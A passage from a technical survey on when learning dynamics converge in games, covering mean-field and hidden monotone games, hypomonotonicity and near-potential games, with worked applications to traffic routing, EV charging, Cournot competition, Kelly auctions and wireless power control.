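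This lower bound comes from the anchor, not from the difficulty of the game. In the static two-place game, the anchor pulls towards the starting point with strength γ/k in round k, and crowd aversion pulls towards one half with strength about 1/√k times the remaining gap. The two pulls balance at a gap of order 1/√k. With γ = 2, a crowd that starts entirely at A is still about 0.01 from one half after 10,000 rounds. Gradient play with η = 0.1 gets closer than that in 18 rounds. Faster methods for this class of games may exist, and Aydın and colleagues suggest optimistic or extragradient versions could reach a rate of 1/T.

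### Displacement monotonicity

The Lasry–Lions condition compares the shares of people at fixed places. When players choose positions on a line or in space, another condition compares what happens as the people themselves move. Let X and Y be two ways of placing the players, with distributions m_X and m_Y. The game is displacement monotone if, for all X and Y, the average over players of

(∇r(X, m_X) − ∇r(Y, m_Y))·(X − Y)

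is at most zero, where ∇ is the slope in the player's own position. This is ordinary monotonicity of a game with an average over players in place of a sum. It implies that payoffs are concave in a player's own position: if a few players at p swap places with equally many at q, the distribution stays the same, so the slope must not increase between p and q.

Neither condition implies the other. Write a for the average position.

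| Payoff | Lasry–Lions sum | Displacement average | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| −x²/2 + xa/2, any x | (a − a′)²/2, so it fails | At most −½ times the average of (X − Y)², so it holds | Everyone at 0 |
| x²/2 − 2xa, x between −1 and 1 | −2(a − a′)², so it holds | Positive when two groups swap places, so it fails | Half at −1, half at 1 |

In the first game people like to be on the same side as the crowd, which the Lasry–Lions condition rules out. Displacement monotonicity allows this attraction as long as the curvature of each player's objective in their own position outweighs it. The contraction proof for strongly monotone games then carries over, with distance measured by the average squared distance between each player's positions in two runs. Each round of gradient play multiplies the crowd's average position by 1 − η/2 and the distances between players by 1 − η. Displacement monotonicity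 fails if the attraction is four times as strong, 2xa instead of xa/2. If positions must also lie between −1 and 1, then everyone at −1, everyone at 0 and everyone at 1 are all equilibria.

The second game has one equilibrium distribution, and fictitious play on shares approaches it. Gradient play on positions can get stuck elsewhere. Suppose 70 percent of people are at 1 and the rest at −1, so that a = 0.4. People at 1 earn −0.3 and would earn 1.3 at −1, but a small step inwards would lower their payoff, so nobody moves. Gradient play gets stuck in this way for any share at 1 between 25 and 75 percent, except one half, which is the equilibrium. The Lasry–Lions condition therefore supports learning rules that shift people between places, while displacement monotonicity supports rules that move each person gradually.

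Fictitious play also has two forms that match this distinction, one that averages distributions and one that averages actions. If the crowd was at −1 in one round and at 1 in the next, the first form puts half the people at each end, and the second puts everyone at 0. Meynard (2026), in *Learning Controls in Mean Field Games*, proves that the second form converges to the set of equilibria when the game has a potential and costs are convex in a player's own position and control. The theorem places no monotonicity condition on the crowd's influence, so it also covers games with several equilibria. Meynard points out that this convexity is weaker than displacement monotonicity, and makes no claim about how fast play converges.

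### From a continuum to N players

Suppose that N players independently follow a mean-field equilibrium policy. The actual shares in S states then differ from the predicted ones by at most √(S/N) in total, on average. If the crowd doesn't affect movement, one player's deviation changes the shares by at most another 2/N. Let payoffs change by at most L times the total change in shares. Comparing the deviating player's payoff with its mean-field value in each of H rounds shows that it can gain at most

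2HL(√(S/N) + 1/N).

The policy is thus an approximate equilibrium, with an error that shrinks like 1/√N and grows in proportion to the horizon. With 100 states, 10 rounds and L = 1/2, reducing the error to 0.1 takes about a million players. N must be much larger than the number of states for the error to be small, and the building in Perolat and colleagues' experiments has 800,000 positions. The bound also does not cover their payoff −log μ, which is too steep near μ = 0 to have a finite L.

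The error can grow exponentially with the horizon when the crowd does affect movement. Suppose that in each round people go to A with probability 1/2 + 2(x − 1/2), capped at 0 and 1, where x is the share currently at A. In the continuum, an even split lasts forever. With a million independent players, chance typically puts the first split off by about 0.0005, and each round doubles the imbalance, so nearly everybody can be in one place after about ten rounds.

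Monotonicity carries over only approximately to games with finitely many players. In the N-player version of the crowd-averse two-place game, let p_i be player i's probability of choosing A. The game Jacobian has zeros on the diagonal and 2/N everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are 2(N − 1)/N, for equal changes in all the p_i, and −2/N, for changes that leave their sum unchanged. Because −2/N is negative, the game is not monotone for any finite N.

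Every player tossing a fair coin is an exact equilibrium but also a saddle. Each round of gradient play multiplies the differences between players by 1 + 2η/N, until (for even N) half of them always go to A and the other half always go to B. With 1,000 players and η = 0.1, the differences take nearly 20,000 rounds to grow fifty-fold. The total share at A approaches one half within a few dozen rounds, so the mean-field model predicts the crowd's behaviour correctly long before any individual's behaviour settles.

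### What the model leaves out

The standard model assumes identical players, but it can allow some differences between them. Hadikhanloo lets players have different sets of actions, such as paths from different starting points. Perolat and colleagues allow several populations with different payoffs, though each population must still be large.

Anonymity is harder to relax. Players react to the distribution and not to one another, so nobody can build a reputation, favour a partner or punish a particular rival. Such a model can't represent two sellers who keep prices high because each expects the other to retaliate.

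Each player also has to be small. A firm with 30 percent of a market changes the distribution when it acts, so a good plan for that firm accounts for the change. Many small players can also change the distribution if their choices are correlated, because the 1/√N error depends on independent randomness. If a thousand drivers follow one navigation app that tosses one coin for all of them, they all take the same road instead of splitting evenly as the model predicts.

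## Hidden and approximate structure

The convergence conditions so far concern the variables that the players adjust. A neural network player adjusts its weights, but payoffs depend only on the network's outputs. A game that is monotone in the outputs is often not monotone in the weights. The conditions also assume that the payoff model is exact, while real payoffs differ at least slightly from any model of them.

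### Hidden monotone games

In a hidden monotone game, player i chooses parameters θ_i, a smooth map χ_i turns them into an output x_i = χ_i(θ_i), and the payoffs depend only on the outputs:

u_i(θ) = v_i(χ_1(θ_1), …, χ_N(θ_N)).

The game would be monotone if the players could choose their outputs directly. Let G be its pseudo-gradient in terms of the outputs.

A game with one player and one parameter shows how monotonicity can disappear. The player sets a probability through the sigmoid function x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and earns −(x − 1/2)²/2. In terms of x, the game is strongly monotone with μ = 1. In terms of θ,

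F(θ) = (x − 1/2)·x(1 − x),

where x(1 − x) is the slope of the sigmoid. F rises with θ only while |θ| is below 1.32, that is, while x is between 0.21 and 0.79. Farther out, the sigmoid flattens and F falls back towards zero. Since F(2) is 0.040 and F(4) is 0.0085, the monotonicity product for these two points is −0.063.

The equilibrium θ = 0 is still variationally stable, so gradient play with small steps converges, but it can be very slow. With a step size of 16, which is 1/L here, a player who starts at θ = 10 needs about 2,800 rounds to bring x within 0.01 of 1/2.

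Convergence in continuous time also extends to several players if each has one parameter and an increasing map. Let

V = Σ_i ∫ (χ_i(s) − x_i*)/χ_i′(s) ds, integrated from θ_i* to θ_i.

Under plain gradient play, θ_i moves at the rate −χ_i′(θ_i)G_i, so the slopes cancel and dV/dt = −G(x)·(x − x*). With sigmoids, V also grows without limit as the parameters do, so play converges if the output game is strictly monotone and its equilibrium probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. The slopes generally don't cancel when several parameters jointly determine a player's outputs, as in a neural network.

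### The preconditioned step

Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Hidden Structures in Non-Convex Games for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, restore the cancellation by changing the update. Let J_i be the matrix of derivatives of χ_i. Each player takes the step

θ_i ← θ_i + η(J_iᵀJ_i)⁺∇_i u_i(θ),

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which extends the ordinary inverse to singular matrices. By the chain rule, ∇_i u_i = −J_iᵀG_i. To first order, the step therefore changes the output by −ηJ_i(J_iᵀJ_i)⁺J_iᵀG_i. If the player can move its output in every direction by adjusting its parameters, the product of matrices in front of G_i is the identity. The outputs then follow ordinary gradient play in the monotone game, apart from an error of order η².

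Sakos and colleagues prove these rates:

- With exact gradients and a small fixed step, the outputs converge geometrically if the output game is strongly monotone.
- With noisy gradients and steps of order 1/t, the expected squared distance of the outputs from equilibrium is of order 1/t in the same games.
- If the output game is only monotone, the average output has an expected gap of order log(t)/√t. In general, though, players have no efficient way to find parameters that produce the average output.

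The proofs assume that each player has its own parameters. If two players shared a network, one player's step would also change the other's output. Each player must know its own map well enough to compute J_i, but need not be able to invert the map. J_i must also never lose rank, or gradient play can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. For example, a player with output x = θ³ and payoff −(x − 1)²/2 has zero gradient at θ = 0, although it would do better at θ = 1.

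The rates also require the singular values of J_i to stay between two positive constants at all parameter values. The sigmoid violates the lower limit. In the one-player example, the preconditioned step is θ ← θ − η sinh θ. With η = 0.1, the method converges only from starting points with |θ| below about 5.4. A player who starts at θ = 4 gets within 0.01 of the best output in about 33 rounds, but one who starts at θ = 10 jumps to −1,091 and then much farther in the other direction.

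No map with bounded outputs can meet the lower limit everywhere. If a unit change in output never required more than a fixed amount of parameter movement, a player could keep pushing its output in one direction without bound. The theorems therefore cover networks that output probabilities only if play stays in a region where the limits hold.

In all the experiments by Sakos and colleagues, the players choose the inputs to such networks, whose weights are random and fixed, and the outputs are probabilities in four small games. The payoffs include a quadratic penalty centred on the known equilibrium, which makes the output games strongly monotone. The preconditioned method converged geometrically in all four. Plain gradient play reached equilibrium erratically in matching pennies, where each player has one parameter, and stayed at a roughly constant distance from equilibrium in a game where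 30 players with five parameters each decide whether to visit a bar that may be crowded.

### Approximate steps in output space

A player can avoid the pseudoinverse by treating each round as a fitting problem. In *Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses*, D'Orazio, Vucetic and colleagues (2024) set a target output x − ηG(x) and use any standard optimizer to move the network's output towards it. The preconditioned step is equivalent to one step of Gauss–Newton, a classical fitting algorithm, on this problem.

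Each fit can be imperfect. Suppose every output is possible and the fit leaves an error of at most αη|G(x)|, where α < 1. D'Orazio and colleagues prove geometric convergence for small steps if G is strongly monotone and Lipschitz and

α < μ/L.

Any α below 1 is enough for minimising a single smooth function, but not for games. A counterexample is the game (1, 1, −1), where μ/L = 1/√2. If an optimizer follows only the players' effects on each other and ignores their own curvature, it takes the step of the zero-sum game (0, 1, −1). The error in this step is η|x|, and the exact step has length η|G(x)| = √2η|x|, so α = 1/√2, and play spirals outward at every step size. This α equals the theorem's limit, μ/L, so the limit cannot be raised in general.

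The theorem counts rounds of play, not the optimizer's steps within each round. Fitting a network is a non-convex problem, so the optimizer is not guaranteed to reach the required accuracy quickly, or at all.

### Hypomonotone games

A game is hypomonotone if, for some ρ > 0,

(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≥ −ρ|x − y|² for all x and y.

A game is hypomonotone with constant ρ if F(x) + ρx is monotone. Gao and Pavel call these games weakly monotone. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every game with an L-Lipschitz F is hypomonotone with ρ = L, so the condition alone does not imply convergence. For example, the game (1, 2, 2) has ρ = 1, and gradient play moves away from its saddle.

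Convergence is possible when rotation is strong compared with ρ. For example, the ring of three players from the section on potential games has concave payoffs, and the symmetric part of its Jacobian has smallest eigenvalue −0.5, so ρ = 0.5. The full Jacobian has eigenvalues −0.5 ± 2.6i, so plain gradient play spirals outward.

Heavy Anchor, the method described earlier in which a centre c pulls on the players with strength β and follows them at rate α, can reverse this. For a quadratic game without constraints whose Jacobian has eigenvalues −r ± iq with r > 0, Gadjov and Pavel prove that the corresponding motion dies out if

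r < β < (r² + q²)/r

and α is small enough. Both limits on β follow from imagining that the centre moves very slowly.

1. With c fixed, the pull changes the real part of the eigenvalue from −r to β − r. The players settle only if this is positive.
2. They then settle at a point whose component along c, measured from the equilibrium, is β(β − r)/((β − r)² + q²) times as long as c. The centre moves inward when this factor is below 1, which gives the upper limit.

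In the ring, β can be anywhere between 0.5 and 14. With β = 1, α must be below about 2.1. At a step size of 0.1, gradient play eventually multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1.082 per round, and the optimistic method by 1.023. Heavy Anchor with α = β = 1 multiplies it by 0.986, so the players converge. For the saddle in (1, 2, 2), r = 1 and q = 0, so both limits on β are 1 and no value of β works.

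Gadjov and Pavel also cover non-quadratic games, provided F is Lipschitz and |x − y| ≤ R|F(x) − F(y)| for all x and y. The limits on β become ρ and 1/(ρR²), which are again 0.5 and 14 for the ring.

In another version, players estimate the others' actions by exchanging messages with neighbours. In a simulated ten-player game where F has Lipschitz constant 6, the proof requires players to multiply their disagreements with neighbours by more than 3,400. Factors this large mean that a discrete version of the method needs very small steps.

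### The margin in strong monotonicity

In a strongly monotone game, ordinary gradient play tolerates errors in F. Suppose the true pseudo-gradient is F + E, where F is strongly monotone with constant μ and E has Lipschitz constant ε. The monotonicity product for E is at least −ε|x − y|², so the product for F + E is at least

(μ − ε)|x − y|².

If ε < μ, the true game is therefore also strongly monotone, and gradient play with small enough steps converges to its unique equilibrium.

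Some errors are small but change rapidly, such as 0.1·sin(100x) added to F(x) = x. Their Lipschitz constant is large, and they can create many equilibria. But if |E| never exceeds δ, no new equilibrium x̃ can be far from the old equilibrium x*. Adding the variational inequalities for x* and x̃ gives

μ|x̃ − x*|² ≤ −E(x̃)·(x̃ − x*) ≤ δ|x̃ − x*|,

so |x̃ − x*| ≤ δ/μ.

Play also stays near x*, even if the disturbance changes from round to round. The contraction proof showed that an undisturbed round multiplies the distance to x* by at most q = √(1 − 2ημ + η²L²). A disturbance of size δ or less adds at most ηδ. If η < 2μ/L², then q < 1 and the distance eventually falls to about

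ηδ/(1 − q) or less.

For small η, 1 − q is about ημ, so this bound approaches δ/μ. In (1, 3, −3), where μ = 1, the bound is 1.95δ at η = 0.1 and 1.05δ at η = 0.01. A disturbance that always pushes the players outward keeps them about δ from x* when steps are small, so the bound cannot be much lower. If the disturbance fades to zero, play converges to x*.

Monotonicity alone gives no such margin. In (1, 1, 1), with both actions between −1 and 1, changing b and c to 0.99 reduces the line of equilibria to the origin. Changing them to 1.01 sends the players to opposite corners unless they start with x = y. Any constant disturbance, however small, that raises player 1's gradient and lowers player 2's by the same amount also moves the players along the line to a corner. In (0, 1, −1), any steady outward push drives the players to the edge of the allowed set.

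In monotone games, the players' average action is less sensitive to disturbances. On a set of diameter D, a disturbance of size δ adds at most δD to the bound on the average action's gap.

### Near-potential games

The counterpart for potential games uses the distance to the nearest potential game. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, study finite games and compare how much a player gains by changing its move in each of two games. The distance between the games is the largest difference between these gains, over all players and all changes of one player's move. A convex optimisation problem finds the potential game at the smallest distance. They give this example, where each player chooses A or B:

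| Moves | Original payoffs | Nearest potential game |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 8, 2 | 7, 3 |
| A, B | 8, 8 | 9, 7 |
| B, A | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| B, B | 12, 10 | 11, 11 |

Suppose the players change moves one at a time, from (A, A) to (B, A), (B, B), (A, B) and back. In the original game, the movers' payoffs change by −6, 8, −4 and −6, which add up to −8. In a potential game the total must be zero, so at least one of the four changes must differ from its original value by 2 or more. In the game in the table, each differs by exactly 2, so no potential game is closer.

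Let δ be the game's distance to a potential game with potential φ, and h the number of joint moves. In better-response play, players take turns switching to moves that raise their own payoff. Candogan and colleagues prove that play eventually stays among joint moves where no player can gain more than δh by deviating. If play keeps returning to a joint move, it follows loops of at most h improving moves. Around a loop, φ returns to its starting value, and each mover's gain differs from the change in φ by at most δ. The gains therefore add up to at most δh, and since each gain is positive, none exceeds δh.

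The bound can be too loose to be useful. In the example, δh = 8, and no player can gain more than 8 by deviating from any joint move, so every joint move satisfies the bound. Better-response play nevertheless reaches the equilibrium (B, B). With ten players who have two moves each, h is 1,024, so the bound is small only if the game is extremely close to a potential game.

Candogan and colleagues also study fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the frequencies of the others' past moves. If the game has finitely many equilibria and δ is small enough, these frequencies approach a neighbourhood of the equilibria whose size goes to zero as δ does.

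Being close to a game where play converges does not guarantee convergence. In one example, changing a single payoff from 0.01 to −0.01 turns a game in which better-response play reaches an equilibrium into one in which it cycles forever. Neither game is close to a potential game. In both, the payoff changes around the square of strategy profiles add up to about 4, so the distance to a potential game is about 1, while payoffs only go up to 2.

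These theorems do not cover gradient play, but the ascent argument for potential games extends to it. Suppose F = −∇P + E in a game without constraints, where ∇P has Lipschitz constant L and |E| ≤ δ. With a step size η ≤ 1/L, each round changes P by at least

(η/2)(|∇P(x)|² − δ²).

The potential therefore rises whenever its slope is steeper than δ. If P is bounded above, the long-run average of the squared slope is at most δ². When P is strongly concave with constant μ, a slope of at most δ puts the players within δ/μ of the maximum. In other potential games, points with a small slope may be far from any equilibrium. Markov α-potential games, described earlier, extend this idea to games with changing states.

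## Uses in networks, energy and markets

The engineers who run a network or a market often choose the rules of the game, so they can look for a convergence condition before anyone plays. In most of the cases below, each player pays a cost per unit that depends on the total use of a shared resource. Let x_i be player i's use, y the total and T(y) the cost per unit. Player i then loses x_iT(y), and the game Jacobian is

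J = T′(y)(I + 11ᵀ) + T″(y)x1ᵀ,

where 1 is the vector of ones. If T rises in a straight line, only the first part remains. With N players its eigenvalues are T′ and (N + 1)T′, so the game is strongly monotone. If T is curved, J is usually not symmetric, and strong curvature can make the game lose monotonicity.

### Routing

Suppose each driver picks one route through a road network, and a road e with n_e drivers delays each of them by c_e(n_e). The economist Robert Rosenthal found an exact potential for this congestion game:

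P = −Σ_e [c_e(1) + c_e(2) + … + c_e(n_e)].

A driver who leaves road e removes the term c_e(n_e), the delay the driver escapes. Joining a road adds c_e(n_e + 1), the delay the driver will suffer there. P therefore changes by exactly as much as the driver's payoff, for any network and any delay functions. If drivers switch one at a time to faster routes, P rises with every switch, so the switching must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

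When drivers choose probabilities over routes, J has zeros on its diagonal, as in the two-place game with N players. The drivers' game is therefore not monotone unless the drivers don't affect one another.

With a continuum of drivers, an integral replaces the sum. If f_e is the flow on road e, the potential is

P = −Σ_e ∫₀^{f_e} c_e(s) ds,

which is minus the convex function that Martin Beckmann introduced in the 1950s. Where P is highest, all the routes in use take equally long and no unused route is faster. This is a Wardrop equilibrium, in which each driver treats the traffic as fixed. P is concave if delays never fall as traffic rises, so the game is monotone and a planner can find the equilibrium by maximising one concave function.

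Orda, Rom and Shimkin (1993), in *Competitive Routing in Multiuser Communication Networks*, study a case between these two, in which a few large senders each split their traffic over several routes. For example, let N senders share one unit of traffic equally. Link A has a delay equal to its total traffic y, and link B always has a delay of 1. If sender i puts x_i on link A, adding a little more traffic there increases its total delay by y + x_i per unit added, because the extra traffic also slows the rest of its traffic on that link. At equilibrium this equals 1, the increase per unit on link B, so each sender puts 1/(N + 1) on link A.

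| Senders | Traffic on link A | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Continuum | 1 | 1 |

A single sender bears all the delay it causes, so it minimises the average delay. As the number of senders grows, each bears a smaller share of the delay it causes, and the outcome approaches the Wardrop equilibrium. With two senders, the Jacobian J has eigenvalues 1 and 3, and gradient play with a step of 1/2 halves the distance to equilibrium every round.

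Steeper delays can fail Rosen's test. Orda and colleagues state that with two senders, a delay that grows like y^m passes for m up to 7 but fails from m = 8. The test is hardest to pass when one sender carries nearly all the traffic on a link. The symmetric part of J, divided by T′, then has a determinant close to (m + 1)(7 − m)/4. For N senders, the same calculation limits m to (3N + 1)/(N − 1), which falls towards 3 as N grows. A delay that grows like y⁴ therefore passes with up to five senders and fails with six.

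Unequal weights don't help here. If some weights passed the test, the same weights in any other order would also pass, because the senders are interchangeable. The average over all orders would pass too, and it gives every sender the same weight.

The test is harder to pass when delay grows without limit near a link's capacity C. With a delay of 1/(C − y) and two senders with equal demands, the game passes if their combined demand is at most C and fails if each sender's demand exceeds three quarters of C. Orda and colleagues therefore regard the test as useful mainly for lightly loaded networks.

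Orda and colleagues prove uniqueness without the test for any number of parallel links between two points, provided that a sender's marginal cost on a link rises with both its own traffic and the total traffic on that link. At an equilibrium, each sender i has the same marginal cost λ_i on all the links it uses. Suppose there were two equilibria, and consider the links that carry more total traffic at the second.

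1. A sender whose λ_i is no higher at the second equilibrium sends no more on any of these links, because they are more congested than before.
2. A sender whose λ_i is higher sends at least as much on every other link. Its total demand is fixed, so it sends no more on these links in total.
3. These links therefore cannot carry more traffic at the second equilibrium, which is a contradiction.

So each link carries the same total traffic at both equilibria, and a similar comparison shows that each sender's own traffic on the link is the same too. The argument fails on general networks, where routes overlap, and Orda and colleagues give a network with four nodes and two senders that has more than one equilibrium. Shimkin concludes in *A Survey of Uniqueness Results for Selfish Routing* that uniqueness requires further conditions on either the costs or the shape of the network. Altman, Başar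 and colleagues prove uniqueness on general networks in *Competitive Routing in Networks With Polynomial Costs*, for a class of polynomial costs taken from road-traffic models.

Orda and colleagues prove convergence only for two senders on two links who take turns switching to their best replies. Whenever one sender moves traffic onto a link, the other moves traffic off it, so each sender's flow on each link changes in only one direction and must settle.

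### Charging electric vehicles

In an aggregative game, each player's payoff depends on its own action and on the average of everyone's actions. Paccagnan and colleagues model the overnight charging of M electric vehicles this way. Each owner chooses how much to charge in each hour, up to a maximum rate, and needs a given total by the end of the night. The price in each hour is an increasing function p of that hour's average charging rate σ, and each owner wants the lowest bill.

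If p is a straight line with slope c, then J = (c/M)(I + 11ᵀ) for every hour, so F is strongly monotone with μ = c/M. If p curves upwards, Paccagnan and colleagues show that F is still strongly monotone as long as

p′ > x̄p″/8,

where x̄ is the highest charging rate. The 8 comes from the worst case for the curved part of J, in which a quarter of the fleet charges at full speed and the rest does not charge at all.

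They treat this condition as sufficient for concave price functions too, but it is not sufficient for very small fleets. For example, if a single vehicle buys x units at a price of 1 − e^(−5x) per unit, its bill is no longer convex once x exceeds 0.4. In a large fleet, each vehicle moves the average so little that the problem disappears.

At a Nash equilibrium, each owner allows for their own small effect on the price. At a Wardrop equilibrium, they treat the price as given. The Wardrop version of the game always has a concave potential, because the price in an hour depends only on that hour's average. The Nash version has no potential if the price is curved. The two kinds of equilibrium are close in large fleets:

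- At a Wardrop equilibrium, no vehicle can save more than a constant divided by M by changing its plan.
- The fleet's average charging plans at the two equilibria differ by at most a constant divided by √M.

Paccagnan and colleagues simulated 100 vehicles charging over 24 hours with a square-root price. They capped the fleet's average charging rate at 0.55 kW and used a coordinator who imposes a shadow price for the cap. Without the cap, the vehicles would fill the night-time dip in demand until total consumption was flat. The cap binds in the middle of the night, so the fleet moves some charging to other hours. As the number of vehicles M grew, the gap between the Nash and Wardrop averages shrank roughly like 1/√M and stayed far below the proven bound.

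The fleet's size also affects how fast gradient play converges. With a straight-line price of slope 1, 100 vehicles and no cap, μ is 0.01 and L is 1.01. Reducing the distance from equilibrium to a thousandth then takes up to 349 rounds, even with the best fixed step. If each owner also has a private cost of 0.05x² in each hour, for battery wear or as a fee set by the operator, both constants rise by 0.1 and 35 rounds are enough. In simulations by Paccagnan and colleagues with this private cost and price slope, the number of updates did not appear to grow with the fleet, which fits the calculation.

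The same approach applies to drivers in Oldenburg, Germany, on a map with 175 junctions and 213 roads. Each driver chooses the probability of using each road and dislikes departing from a preferred route. This dislike adds the curvature that makes the Wardrop version strongly monotone. For the Nash version, the proof also requires more than 16 drivers, because travel times curve upwards where queues begin to form.

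In a simulation with 60 drivers by Paccagnan and colleagues, 10 percent used one particular road, where the queuing time was 7.28 minutes. Capping that road's share of drivers at 3 percent cut its queuing time to 1.42 minutes but visibly increased queuing on the alternative route.

### Cournot competition

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output Y rises. With a price of a − βY and a unit cost of c, firm i's profit is (a − c − βY)x_i. This is the routing model with revenue in place of delay, so J = β(I + 11ᵀ). For n firms, μ = β and L = β(n + 1). J is symmetric, and the potential is

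P = (a − c)Y − β(Σ_i x_i² + Σ_{i<j} x_ix_j).

For three firms with a = 10, c = 1 and β = 1, each firm's marginal profit is 9 − Y − x_i. Setting it to zero for all three gives an output of 2.25 each, a price of 3.25 and a profit of about 5.06 per firm. If the firms start at zero and use gradient play with a step of 0.1, the gap to equilibrium shrinks by 40 percent every round, and after ten rounds each firm's output is within 0.014 of 2.25.

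Simultaneous best replies do not converge in this market. When nobody produces, each firm's best output is 4.5. When the other two produce 4.5 each, its best output is zero. The firms therefore alternate between these two outputs forever. Gradient play converges for any step size below 0.5.

A Cournot game need not be monotone if the price is not linear in total output. Shi and Zhang (2019), in *No-Regret Learning in Cournot Games*, give a counterexample with four firms, each with a unit cost of 0.05. The price is 1 − Y for total output Y up to 1, and zero above that. If each firm produces 0.24, raising its own output slightly lowers its profit at a rate of 0.25. If each produces 0.26, the price is already zero and cannot fall further, so the rate is only 0.05. F has fallen although every action has risen, and the monotonicity product is −0.016.

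The slope of a firm's profit jumps upwards where the price reaches zero, so the payoffs are not concave either. The equilibrium is still unique, at x_i* = 0.19 for each firm, and it is globally variationally stable:

- If Y is at most 1, F(x)·(x − x*) = |x − x*|² + (Y − 0.76)².
- If Y is above 1, F(x)·(x − x*) = 0.05(Y − 0.76), which is more than 0.012.

Gradient play with any fixed step below 0.4 brings the firms closer to x* in every round, but progress is slow while the price is zero. With a step of 0.1, each firm then cuts its output by only 0.005 per round, so firms that each start with an output of 1 need 150 rounds to reach the point where the price begins to rise above zero. In simulations by Shi and Zhang, firms that saw their gradients and firms that saw only their profits both converged, but more slowly than in the same market without the price floor.

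Shi and Zhang also claim that all no-regret rules converge in Cournot games with a concave, falling price and convex costs. Their proof assumes that one fixed output can earn at least as much as the best reply to each round's outputs, but a fixed output can earn at most that much. The stability calculation supports a narrower conclusion about gradient play in this example.

### The Kelly auction

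The Kelly auction allocates a divisible resource such as bandwidth. Each player i submits and pays a bid b_i and receives the share β_i = b_i/B, where B is the total of all bids. The player's payoff is U_i(β_i) − b_i, where the value U_i is increasing and concave.

This is the auction mentioned earlier, in which Rosen's condition fails for any weights. If all the other players bid zero, the remaining player gets everything at any positive bid. Its marginal payoff is then the same at all its positive bids, so the product in the condition is zero. With two bidders, linear values of equal size and equal weights, the Jacobian test does pass wherever both bids are positive. For general values, Altman and colleagues, who pointed out the problem, compare shares instead of bids and multiply each player's marginal payoff by B. Their condition, generalised diagonal strict concavity, requires

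Σ_i (β_i − β_i′)(BF_i(b) − B′F_i(b′)) > 0

for any two sets of bids b and b′ with different shares. (Their general version also allows weights and other scaling functions in place of B.) The proof takes three steps.

1. For the Kelly auction, BF_i = B − U_i′(β_i)(1 − β_i). The shares add up to one in both cases, so B and B′ cancel from the sum. What remains is positive, because U_i′(β)(1 − β) falls as β rises.
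2. If b and b′ are both equilibria, player i cannot gain by moving from b_i towards β_i′B, so BF_i(b)(β_i′ − β_i) ≥ 0. As in Rosen's uniqueness proof, adding up these inequalities for both equilibria makes the sum at most zero, so the two equilibria must have the same shares.
3. Any player with a positive bid has B = U_i′(β_i)(1 − β_i), so the shares fix the total of the bids, and the equilibrium is unique.

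Suppose the whole resource is worth 2 to the first player and 1 to the second, and the value of a share is proportional to its size. Step 3 gives 2(1 − β_1) = β_1, so the first player gets 2/3. The bids are 4/9 and 2/9. The total value is 5/3, compared with 2 if the first player got everything. Altman and colleagues cite a proof by Johari and Tsitsiklis that the loss never exceeds 25 percent of the best total.

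The designer can reduce this loss by charging player i only b_i/r_i for a bid of b_i. With r = (4, 1), the first player gets 8/9 and the total value rises to 17/9. The equilibrium is still unique for any positive r_i, and its shares are those of a normalized equilibrium with weights r_i in a related game with a shared constraint. But the designer needs to know something about the players' values to choose good weights.

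Altman and colleagues leave open whether play converges under their condition. Gradient play can overshoot when bids are small, because marginal payoffs become very large near zero. If two players with linear values of 1 both start at 0.01, one step with η = 0.1 raises each bid to 2.41, almost ten times the equilibrium bid of 0.25. A minimum bid would limit such jumps.

### Wireless power control

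Scutari, Facchinei and colleagues (2012), in *Real and Complex Monotone Communication Games*, study transmitters that share several frequency bands. Each transmitter divides a fixed power budget between the bands to maximise its own data rate. In band k, link i's rate is

log(1 + p_i/(n_i + Σ_{j≠i} G_ijp_j)).

Here p_i is the link's power in that band, n_i is the noise, and G_ij is how strongly transmitter j reaches receiver i. Both n_i and G_ij are measured relative to the strength of the link's own signal, so G_ii = 1.

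Let y_i = n_i + Σ_j G_ijp_j be everything that receiver i hears in the band. The slope of the rate is 1/y_i, so F_i = −1/y_i. For two links with equal noise and G_12 = G_21 = g, the symmetric part of J has no negative eigenvalue exactly when

g ≤ 2y_1y_2/(y_1² + y_2²).

If g is at most 1, the ratio of y_2 to y_1 lies between g and 1/g, so the right side is at least 2g/(1 + g²), which is at least g. If g is above 1, the inequality fails whenever y_1 = y_2. So the game is monotone exactly when g ≤ 1 in every band, meaning that the other transmitter reaches each receiver no more strongly than the receiver's own transmitter does.

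With more links, the levels y_i are easier to work with than the rates. A transmitter maximises its rate by water-filling, which means putting power into the quietest bands until y_i is equal in all the bands it uses. If every link uses its full power budget, the powers that equalise y_i also solve the variational inequality with y_i in place of −1/y_i. The levels y_i are linear in the powers, with a Jacobian M whose entries are the G_ij. If the symmetric part of M is positive definite, this variational inequality is strongly monotone and the equilibrium is unique. Scutari and colleagues list this condition among the known results.

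A second condition is that the matrix Γ has a spectral radius below 1. Γ has zeros on its diagonal, and each other entry is the largest value of G_ij across the bands. This condition also ensures that simultaneous water-filling converges, which is the same as gradient play on the levels y_i with a step of 1. In each round, Γ bounds how much a difference in the other links' powers can change a link's own power.

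For example, suppose ten links share two equally noisy bands, with G_ij = 0.2 for all i ≠ j. M has eigenvalues 0.8 and 2.8, so the equilibrium is unique, and each link divides its power equally between the bands. But the spectral radius of Γ is 1.8, and simultaneous water-filling can fail to converge. If every link starts with 55 percent of its power in the first band, all ten have all their power in that band after four rounds, and then they switch bands every round. With a step of 1/2 instead of 1, each link has 50.1 percent of its power in the first band after four rounds, and play converges. A receiver can measure y_i directly, so the update doesn't require information about the other links' powers.

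### What the cases have in common

In all these systems, players affect one another through an aggregate, such as the traffic on a link or the noise in a band. This gives J a simple form that an engineer can check for any number of players, and each player needs to observe only the aggregate and its own situation. Queues and crowded power systems also help, because each extra unit costs at least as much as the one before. However, the routing limits show that costs can rise too steeply for the test to pass.

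Most of these systems also have a designer who can adjust the game. A grid operator can add a fee that increases μ, an auctioneer can choose the weights, and a wireless standard can fix the step size. Scutari and colleagues object that gradient methods are often slow, and that selfish users may abandon them unless an authority imposes them as a protocol. A standards body can impose a protocol on the devices it certifies, but nobody sets the firms' step sizes in a Cournot market, and a firm that knows the demand curve may prefer to jump to its best reply.

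## How often real interactions have this structure

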